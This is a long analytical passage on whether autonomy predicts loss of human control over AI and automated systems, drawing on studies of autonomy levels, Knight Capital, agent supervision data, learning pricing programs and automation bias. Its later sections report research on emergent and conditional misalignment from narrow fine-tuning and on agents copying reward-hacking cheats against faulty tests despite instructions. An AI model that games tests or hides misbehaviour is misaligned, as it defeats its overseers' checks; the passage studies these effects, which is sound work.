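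Suppose a drone's operator decides what to film, while software handles take-off, landing and the route. If the radio link fails, the drone flies home by itself. It is most autonomous when its operator can do nothing, but people chose the flight home in advance as a safeguard. The Board considered these automated functions, including automatic return, to be proven and underused.

The Board wanted designers to state which mental tasks belong to the human and which to the computer. The division could vary between phases of a mission and between levels of command, and designers would have to make the trade-offs visible.

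The Board gave this advice to people who build and buy military systems, and it wanted them to use more autonomy. Levels that are too coarse for designing a drone might still be good enough for deciding which drones to inspect. According to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Board used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits. The people who set those limits have some control, so autonomy in this sense can't mean a complete loss of it.

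*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), prompted by the Board's report, argues more directly against the idea of a single scale. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's summary, the first two myths are that autonomy has one dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. Bradshaw and colleagues instead use the two dimensions described earlier, self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

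Suppose one delivery robot can cross a city unaided but moves only when a dispatcher tells it to, while another chooses its own deliveries but gets stuck at every kerb. Which robot is more autonomous depends on how much weight is given to navigating unaided and how much to choosing tasks. A regulator who combined the two into one score would hide that weighting.

A rule based only on whether a person approves each action avoids this problem, because it concerns only self-directedness. But the link between autonomy and lost control is then partly true by definition, as in the British white paper, and it doesn't show that people also lose the ability to limit harm.

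### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep the levels but base them on the user's role. They treat the level as something developers choose, even for a very capable agent.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over at any time |
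| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or an action needs approval | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent finds the data, analyses it and delivers a finished report.

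Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly what an agent is able to do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore make an agent safer by restricting its tools as well as by involving the user more. Feng and colleagues think even level 5 autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world.

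They also describe two agents at different levels with similar risks. A level 5 agent earns money on its own, while a level 4 agent can do the same once its user approves with one click. A company's safety test might still rate the level 4 agent as safer because it fails to earn money alone.

However, the right-hand column of the table supports using autonomy as a proxy for control. From level 2 to level 5, users gradually lose ways to intervene, so autonomy on this scale does indicate how much people can intervene during use. The argument for separating autonomy from control therefore relies mainly on limits that people set beforehand.

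Feng and colleagues also have trouble measuring autonomy separately from ability. They propose running an agent on a set of tasks, first without help, to find the least help it needs to succeed. An agent that needs none would count as level 5. But this measures what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency. If developers require a very able agent to ask before every step, it might pass all the tasks alone if the testers switched that requirement off, and fail them all if they left it on.

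Their more practical idea is an "autonomy certificate". An outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing either. Because the limit would depend on what the agent can do and where, the same level could be acceptable for one agent and too high for another. Liu and colleagues, who borrowed the five levels for their risk tool, instead call for stricter governance as the level rises.

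### The Knight Capital failure

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and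 nobody checked the work.

When orders with that signal arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no instruction to stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions build up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits for each account and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. While the orders continued, its technicians tried to fix the problem by removing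 the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight did poorly on all three factors in the earlier formula: noticing, acting in time and intervening successfully.

Knight's software sent its orders without anyone's approval, so a rule based on autonomy would have rightly flagged it. The software was simple and the fault involved no learning, but that doesn't make the failure a counterexample to the proxy, because simple code can be highly autonomous.

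The Knight case does show how much control can vary at the same level of autonomy. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. With an automatic block, the software would have been just as autonomous and would probably have lost far less. Another trading group at Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Regulators could not have learned from a measure of autonomy which of Knight's systems had this protection.

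The SEC's rule required brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under this rule. According to the SEC's order, a simple second check of the installation could have averted the failure.

### When an autonomous system does less harm

A system that acts without human approval can be safer than one that requires it. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions a day and get 50 wrong. In the first, a person must approve every decision and catches 20% of the errors, leaving 40. The second acts alone, but limits keep each transaction small enough to recover, and staff reverse 90% of the errors soon afterwards, leaving 5.

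Now suppose that nobody can reverse the actions. The limits still keep each loss small, but all 50 of the autonomous system's errors go uncorrected. The human approver still stops 10 errors, because approval comes before the action. This reverses the ranking, since the system with human approval now leaves 40 errors uncorrected.

The general formula is

$$\text{errors left} = E \times (1-b) \times (1-r)$$

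where *E* is the number of errors, *b* is the share that a person or an automatic limit blocks beforehand, and *r* is the share of the remaining errors that people reverse. If nobody can reverse anything, *r* is zero and the systems differ only in *b*. The autonomous system is then better only if its limits block more than the 20% that the approver catches. If they blocked 30%, for instance, 35 errors would pass and the autonomous system would still be ahead.

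This count is somewhat generous to reversal. A customer whose account a bank wrongly freezes may miss a rent payment before anyone unfreezes it.

Safin and Balta point out that whether people can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover. But developers can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, for example by having an agent create a pending record that a caseworker can correct before it takes effect.

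### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on how people supervise agents in real work, including Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can choose to have all actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

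Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets the fact that experienced users approve less and interrupt more as a change in how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The evidence that experienced users keep the same control is weaker. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that they don't intervene much more often and still leave about 91% of turns alone. Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

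A turn can also contain more work for some users than for others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that the agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts in a task and 5 for novices. If those numbers also applied to experienced and new users, interruptions would have fallen with experience from 1 per 100 actions (5% of turns) to 0.75 (9% of turns). The comparison is rough because someone can have used Claude Code hundreds of times and still be a novice at a particular task.

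Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Comparing the two styles of supervision would require knowing how many harmful actions users stopped, which Anthropic did not measure.

The same study also examined nearly a million tool uses, such as running code or sending a message, by other agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and eight were irreversible, a person could approve just those eight and spend much more time on each.

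Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the classifying and also scored groups of actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automatic system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. The risk scores measure possible harm, so they are weak evidence about control, but in some cases the less autonomous task was rated riskier.

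Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. It says they should not require humans to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells agents that are less useful if they stop at every step. It warns that its findings may not carry over to work other than programming, because programmers can test and review an agent's output unusually easily.

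*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct support for asking users for approval less often. In its experiment, 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat and might reveal private information. Some had to approve every message, some could only watch, and some were asked for approval only when the agent detected something sensitive. The last group felt more in control than those who approved everything, and were better at spotting privacy leaks. Feeling in control is weak evidence of control, but spotting leaks is part of it. The result depends on the agent detecting sensitive messages reliably, and each person used it for only a few minutes.

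### If safeguards are often missing

Defenders of the proxy can accept that autonomy and control are separate and still expect them to be correlated, as height and weight are. When a company stops requiring approval, it removes one safeguard immediately, while replacements such as automatic limits take money and effort. Knight, for example, already had a limit but had not connected it.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, share Shneiderman's human-centred approach but still tie control to autonomy. They argue that, besides the problem of speed, people often can't follow an autonomous system's decisions, which makes direct supervision impossible. They would let AI decide alone only in low-risk tasks and keep the final decision with humans in high-risk ones. Research on how people lose the ability to take over also suggests that the remaining supervisors will be less effective.

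Anthropic's data partly fit this reply. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool uses for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People seem to supervise less closely where errors may be harder to spot. Some of these agents could have safeguards that Anthropic can't see. But Claude also sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

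In the earlier example with reversible actions, an autonomous system leaves 5 errors if it has good safeguards and 50 if it has none, while a system with a human approver leaves 40. If a share *s* of autonomous systems has good safeguards and the rest have none, they leave an average of 50 − 45*s* errors. This average falls below 40 once *s* exceeds about 22%, and autonomy then no longer predicts more errors.

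If approvers caught 60% of errors, they would miss 20 of them, and the autonomous systems would do better on average only if more than about 67% had good safeguards. Anthropic's figure of 80% doesn't show whether the share is that high, because it includes human approval as a safeguard and weak safeguards along with strong ones.

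## The case that learning matters more than autonomy

A company can limit a machine, watch it and approve everything it does, and still not know what it will do next. Critics who put learning first think this unpredictability is the real loss of control. They argue that when a machine's behaviour comes from training, neither its maker nor its user can predict it well enough, whether the machine acts alone or waits for permission.

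### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic version of this argument. The conclusion is about responsibility, but most of the steps are about control:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action.
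2. A manufacturer hands control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do in normal use. The operator is responsible if the machine follows the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
3. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which people can't read as rules. If it also learns during use, its behaviour depends on surroundings the manufacturer never saw.
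4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society can't simply give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

The result is a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lifts learn by trial and error, so they are bound to make some mistakes, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this one. Another example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis, but Matthias points out that nobody would need the program if such an expert were available.

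The cancer program is the more useful example for critics of the proxy. The program has almost no autonomy if a nurse has to approve each diagnosis, but the nurse still can't tell which diagnoses are wrong.

The step from 3 to 4 is open to doubt, because people can limit harm they did not predict, as with the earlier cap on bank transfers. A fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes would have rescued the executive, whatever the lifts had learned. When people can't predict what a system will do, they lose foresight, which is one part of control, and find it harder to choose good limits, but limits can still be useful.

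### Four ways in which learning affects testing

How much foresight people lose depends largely on when the learning happens.

| Kind of system | Example | What tests before release can establish | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, then frozen | X-ray software sold in a single version | How often it errs on cases like those in the test | How it behaves on unfamiliar cases |
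| Periodically retrained | A fraud filter that a bank updates every few months | How the current version behaves | Whether the next version will behave the same way |
| Learning during use | Matthias's lifts | How it behaves at the start, and how its learning tends to go in simulations | What it will learn in a particular building |
| Frozen, but influenced by memory or context | An AI agent that reads its teammates' earlier work | How it behaves with the material testers gave it | How it behaves with material that builds up later |

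These changes wouldn't normally affect an autonomy rating, because they don't alter which actions need a person's approval. The exception is a system that learns to ask for approval less often. A new rating would reflect that change, but a rating from before release would be out of date.

Frozen systems are the easiest to test, and there is a rule of thumb for what a clean result is worth. If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

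$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But this holds only if the testers pick cases at random from the conditions of real use, and they may not know what those conditions are.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give an example of this going badly wrong in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and none of the 800 answers was harmful or hostile. By the rule of thumb, that suggests a failure rate below about 0.4%. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were bad. A tester who didn't know about the recipes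 would have had no particular reason to ask about fishing.

Each new version of a retrained system is also a frozen system, so the question is how much of the old testing still applies to it. The EU's AI Act lets providers of systems that keep learning describe some changes in advance. This works well only if training changes what the provider intended and nothing else.

Systems influenced by context are less familiar. A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same, but its behaviour depends on the text it reads. Developers can test an agent with sample notes and messages, but not with those a team of agents will write over the coming months.

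### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied learning during use. They put two simple learning programs in charge of rival firms in a simulated market. In each period, both programs saw the two prices from the period before and chose one of 15 prices. Each program kept a table of 3,375 values, one for every combination of past prices and next price, and updated one value per period:

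$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the pair of past prices, *a* is the price the program chose, π is the profit it earned and *s′* is the situation that followed. The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ determines how much future profit counts. This method is called Q-learning. The programs tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price their tables rated best. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

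The researchers ran 1,000 sessions per experiment. They measured profit on a scale where 0% is what the firms would earn under normal competition and 100% is what they would earn if they acted as a monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, the programs ended up between 70% and 90%. In the main example the figure was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs set every price without anyone's approval, so an autonomy rating would have been the same from the first period to the last.

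When the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, profits dropped from 85% to about 20% on the scale. A regulator who tested the programs then would have seen fairly competitive prices. But profits climbed again, to somewhat below their earlier level, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

Researchers disagree about why the prices stay high. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. The undercutting lost money more than 95% of the time, so the team concluded that the programs had learned to punish it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and also found high prices. But when they switched learning off and tested the finished strategies, the punishment explanation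 failed. In their view, the programs keep prices high because they never try undercutting, even when it would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a similar explanation, that the programs explore too little. Competition law would treat a cartel differently from a mistake, but customers pay too much in both cases.

The simulations don't show that this happens in real markets. Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be years even if each period lasted a few minutes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing software. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes some evidence from real markets, in research on German petrol stations where margins rose gradually over a couple of years as pricing software spread. However, it adds that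 human sellers have taken about as long to learn to collude.

The simulations also don't show that people couldn't have stopped the programs. A price cap would have worked even if nobody had predicted what the programs would learn, although a firm that earns extra profit has little reason to set one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In these examples, an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, which few people had expected. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

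*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. So the cause was apparently more specific than training on insecure code.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) note that the often-quoted rate of 20% bad answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had chosen in advance. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) scored one set of answers from such models in several reasonable ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

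Replications have given mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting worse answers from all four of the large models trained on insecure code.

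Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the bad behaviour usually appears late in training, after the model has mostly learned its task. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Developers can benefit from this only if they test for unrelated bad behaviour during training.

Further training on harmless data can hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that had already been trained on insecure code on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models then did well on the standard questions, but could still give bad answers when a prompt asked for output as Python code, a format that resembled their original training.

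These models did the same job before and after the retraining, answering when someone asked. Their autonomy did not change, so a rule based on it would not have triggered a new inspection.

But the experiments don't show that ordinary retraining often has such effects, because the researchers chose bad examples on purpose. They also measured offensive or dangerous text, much of which a reader would notice at once, rather than harm to anyone. When Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on unpopular but harmless opinions about art and taste, about 6% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Unusual training data in general may therefore cause some of what researchers attribute to insecure code. That weakens the original explanation, but it would mean regulators have to worry about innocent updates too.

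### Agents that copy cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that an agent's behaviour can shift a great deal without retraining. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on released models, whose weights stayed fixed. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

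Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a file listing their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same autonomy by design. All the agents had the same five tools and a limit of 20 tool uses, and none needed a person's approval.

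Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates helped much more if they came before the system accepted a cheat. Among agents who got a warning, 82% cheated when the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

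Even after a human approver refuses a bad piece of work, other agents may copy it if it stays in a shared file. They would do so in later tasks, which the approver may judge less carefully or not see at all.

The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect also didn't reliably carry over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In large networks of agents, all 3,055 followed the rules on their second problem.

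Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. So the results don't show how often cheating starts by itself in real teams of agents, or whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread the same way. It is also debatable whether imitating other agents counts as learning, since nothing inside the model changes. A critic who thinks learning matters more than autonomy can reply that the tendency to imitate comes from training. Nobody wrote it as a rule, and the low rate of cheating among agents working alone gave little sign of it.

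### A separate category for AI-powered weapons

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, apply this reasoning to war. They want governments to regulate AI-powered weapons separately from older autonomous weapons, which mostly follow fixed rules. Two criteria define the new category, and a system must meet both:

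- It needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks specific to AI, such as drift after deployment or poor performance in places unlike those in its training data.
- The part that relies on machine learning has at least some autonomy and helps to make or inform decisions to use lethal force, even if people oversee it.

The ICRC, by contrast, starts with all autonomous weapons and then singles out those that learn during an attack, so the two approaches cover quite different systems.

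| System | ICRC definition of an autonomous weapon | Proposed category of AI-powered weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Included | Excluded |
| Harpy, the radar-seeking drone | Included | Excluded |
| Drone that picks targets with trained image recognition | Included | Included |
| Trained software that recommends targets to an officer | Excluded | Included |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard the early Harpy as predictable because its tracking functions are simple. They worry about a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and then misidentifies them in a desert. The model might pass every test at home, and its operators might not notice the errors abroad. They also point out that the American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't define which software updates are substantial enough to need a new review, or how often militaries should re-examine a weapon that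 keeps learning.

They propose to ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers. For other AI-powered weapons, they want international testing standards. They think a fixed treaty would soon be out of date, so a voluntary body of states would revise the standards as the technology changes. Each government would test its own weapons, so it could keep the details secret, but it could also hide poor results.

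The category works well for recommendation software, which definitions based on autonomy miss, but its first criterion is hard to apply. Inspectors can easily establish that a weapon uses machine learning, but the testing is largely meant to find out whether the weapon will drift or fail in unfamiliar terrain. They would probably have to assume that any weapon that depends on machine learning carries these risks, which would make learning a proxy too.

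A rule based only on learning would miss landmines, which involve no learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave such weapons to existing law, so their proposal could supplement a definition based on autonomy but not replace it. The proposal also doesn't rely on learning alone, since its second criterion requires a role in the use of force.

### How predictable a frozen system can be

Learning doesn't always make a system less predictable than the alternatives. Calvano and colleagues could read from each finished table what price the program would charge in any of the 225 possible situations. Few companies can predict their human sales managers' pricing that well. Knight Capital's hand-written trading software, by contrast, confused the company's own staff on the day it failed.

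People are also hard to test because investigators can't put a manager through the same market a thousand times and compare the results. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could do this with pricing software by demanding a copy and running it in a replica of the industry. Algorithms might then be easier to police than people, even though nobody wrote their strategies.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. Suppose tests show that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. Matthias thinks this wouldn't guarantee anything about a particular lift, so it wouldn't settle who is responsible when one fails. He may be right about blame, but regulators mostly want to keep harm low across many uses. They already accept statistical evidence for medicines, even though medicines harm some patients whom nobody could have identified in advance.

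The reply works best for small systems in familiar conditions. Nobody can list every prompt a language model might receive, and the fishing example shows how a test can miss a narrow group of prompts. Hand-written programs can have hidden triggers too, as Knight found when it reused an old signal, but an engineer can at least search the code for them. A regulator would therefore learn more by asking how many situations a system can face, and whether it has changed since its last test, than by asking only whether it learned.

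### Deployment as a choice

People choose whether to use a machine, even when they can't predict what it will do. A company that installs learning lifts knows that they will sometimes make mistakes, and can choose slower lifts with fixed rules instead. On this view, people who use an unpredictable machine have accepted a known risk, and they controlled the decision that mattered, which was whether to use it.

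Matthias concedes some of this in the footnotes, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, and that society decides to use a risky technology when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But Matthias argues that refusing the technology isn't realistic, because fixed programs can't handle such complex tasks. This is more convincing for conversation, where no hand-written program has matched a language model, than for lifts, which office towers had long before neural networks.

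*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers courts a way to trace harm back to such choices. The method maps how an AI system, its developers, the companies that adapted or deployed it and its users each contributed to the outcome. Courts would then examine the system's workings for evidence about the people and companies involved. Its safeguards, for instance, would help show how much care its makers took.

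In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that it is hard to hold anyone liable under existing American law, because the user's request was general and lawful and the agents can't be sued. Their method is a proposal for how courts could assign responsibility in such cases, not a description of what courts do now.

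Being responsible for a choice is also different from controlling its consequences. A court can fairly blame a company for releasing an agent without safeguards, but only after the harm has happened. The threat of liability may make the next company more careful, which gives people some indirect control. People have more direct control if they can reverse the decision to deploy, for example by trying the system in one office tower first and returning to fixed rules if too many people get stuck.

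### Learning and the power to act

Learning by itself does little harm. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child and injures them. If the same program controlled a dog on a screen, it could learn to gallop without hurting anyone. The robot dog is dangerous because its new behavior is unexpected, its body is heavy, and nobody is standing by to stop it.

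Matthias, too, treats autonomy as relevant. He argues that designers lose still more control when an agent operates out of their sight, because they may learn of a fault too late to intervene. The claim that control fails whatever the level of autonomy therefore goes further than the paper that inspired it.

A simple formula shows how the factors combine:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times w \times m \times d$$

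where *N* is the number of actions a system attempts, *w* the share that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong actions that nobody stops and *d* the average damage from each. Learning can change *w* without warning. Autonomy mainly affects *m*, and limits on what the system can reach reduce *d*.

Suppose a retrained system starts to get 6% of its actions wrong instead of 1%. If it attempts 1,000 actions and nobody checks them, the number of harmful actions rises from 10 to 60. If an approver catches 60% of the wrong ones, the number rises from 4 to 24. The same change in behaviour adds 50 harmful actions in the first case and 20 in the second, so autonomy multiplies the risk that learning creates. (These figures are invented, and retraining can just as well reduce errors, which is usually why companies do it.)

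The factors may not be independent. If learning produces mistakes that look more plausible, *m* will rise along with *w*, even though the approver works as hard as before. If the approver catches only 10% of wrong actions, the retrained system does harm 54 times with approval and 60 times without it, so the change in what the system has learned matters far more than its autonomy.

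## Whether a human approver provides control

If low autonomy were a reliable sign of control, then making a person approve a system's output should reduce harm. Approvers reduce harm when they stop mistakes, but they can also overrule a system that was right. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. An approver corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Then

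$$\text{share wrong after approval} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

and the approver reduces errors only if $ec > (1-e)f$.

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, 50 were wrong and the approver caught 20% of them, which left 40. If the same approver also spoils 2% of the 950 right decisions, the 19 new errors bring the total to 59, and the company would have done better without an approver. The more accurate the system, the more easily this happens. (If an approver can only refuse, a mistaken refusal may just cause a delay, which often costs less than a wrong action.)

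### How often people catch wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that offers a rough test of whether a human approver provides control. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

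| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who accepted every one of those 40 suggestions would have got 28 right, or 70%. If the rates in the table held across all 40, the least experienced radiologists got about 62% right and the most experienced about 71%. Only the most experienced group did better than blind acceptance, by about one percentage point. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose a high error rate, so the figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. But a more accurate product would make blind acceptance even harder to beat.

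*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

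Participants who got a recommendation changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25% for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People also switched more often if they thought the source was well tested, and generally less often if they had done well in practice rounds. These rates include people who switched to the right answer, so they measure deference more than error.

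In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong answers, because the AI was right in many of the trials. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

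Both groups usually resisted wrong advice, which is fairly good news for people who favour human approval. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the difference between the groups, but their study can't show this, and the public took the test three years earlier. The set-up also helped, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Many approvers see the machine's answer first and may never form their own.

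### Bias that an approver can't see

Some errors cannot be detected by looking at any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white and two non-white candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control its racial bias.

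Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, people favoured white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, people favoured white candidates about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, they favoured non-white candidates about as strongly. With milder bias, which the researchers modelled on real language models, people's choices closely matched the recommendations. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions.

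These participants were online volunteers, not recruiters, and they had little reason to reject any particular recommendation because the recommended candidate was good. The discrimination appeared only across many decisions. Even a conscientious approver who sees five applications at a time would struggle to notice it, but an audit of a thousand decisions could easily find it.

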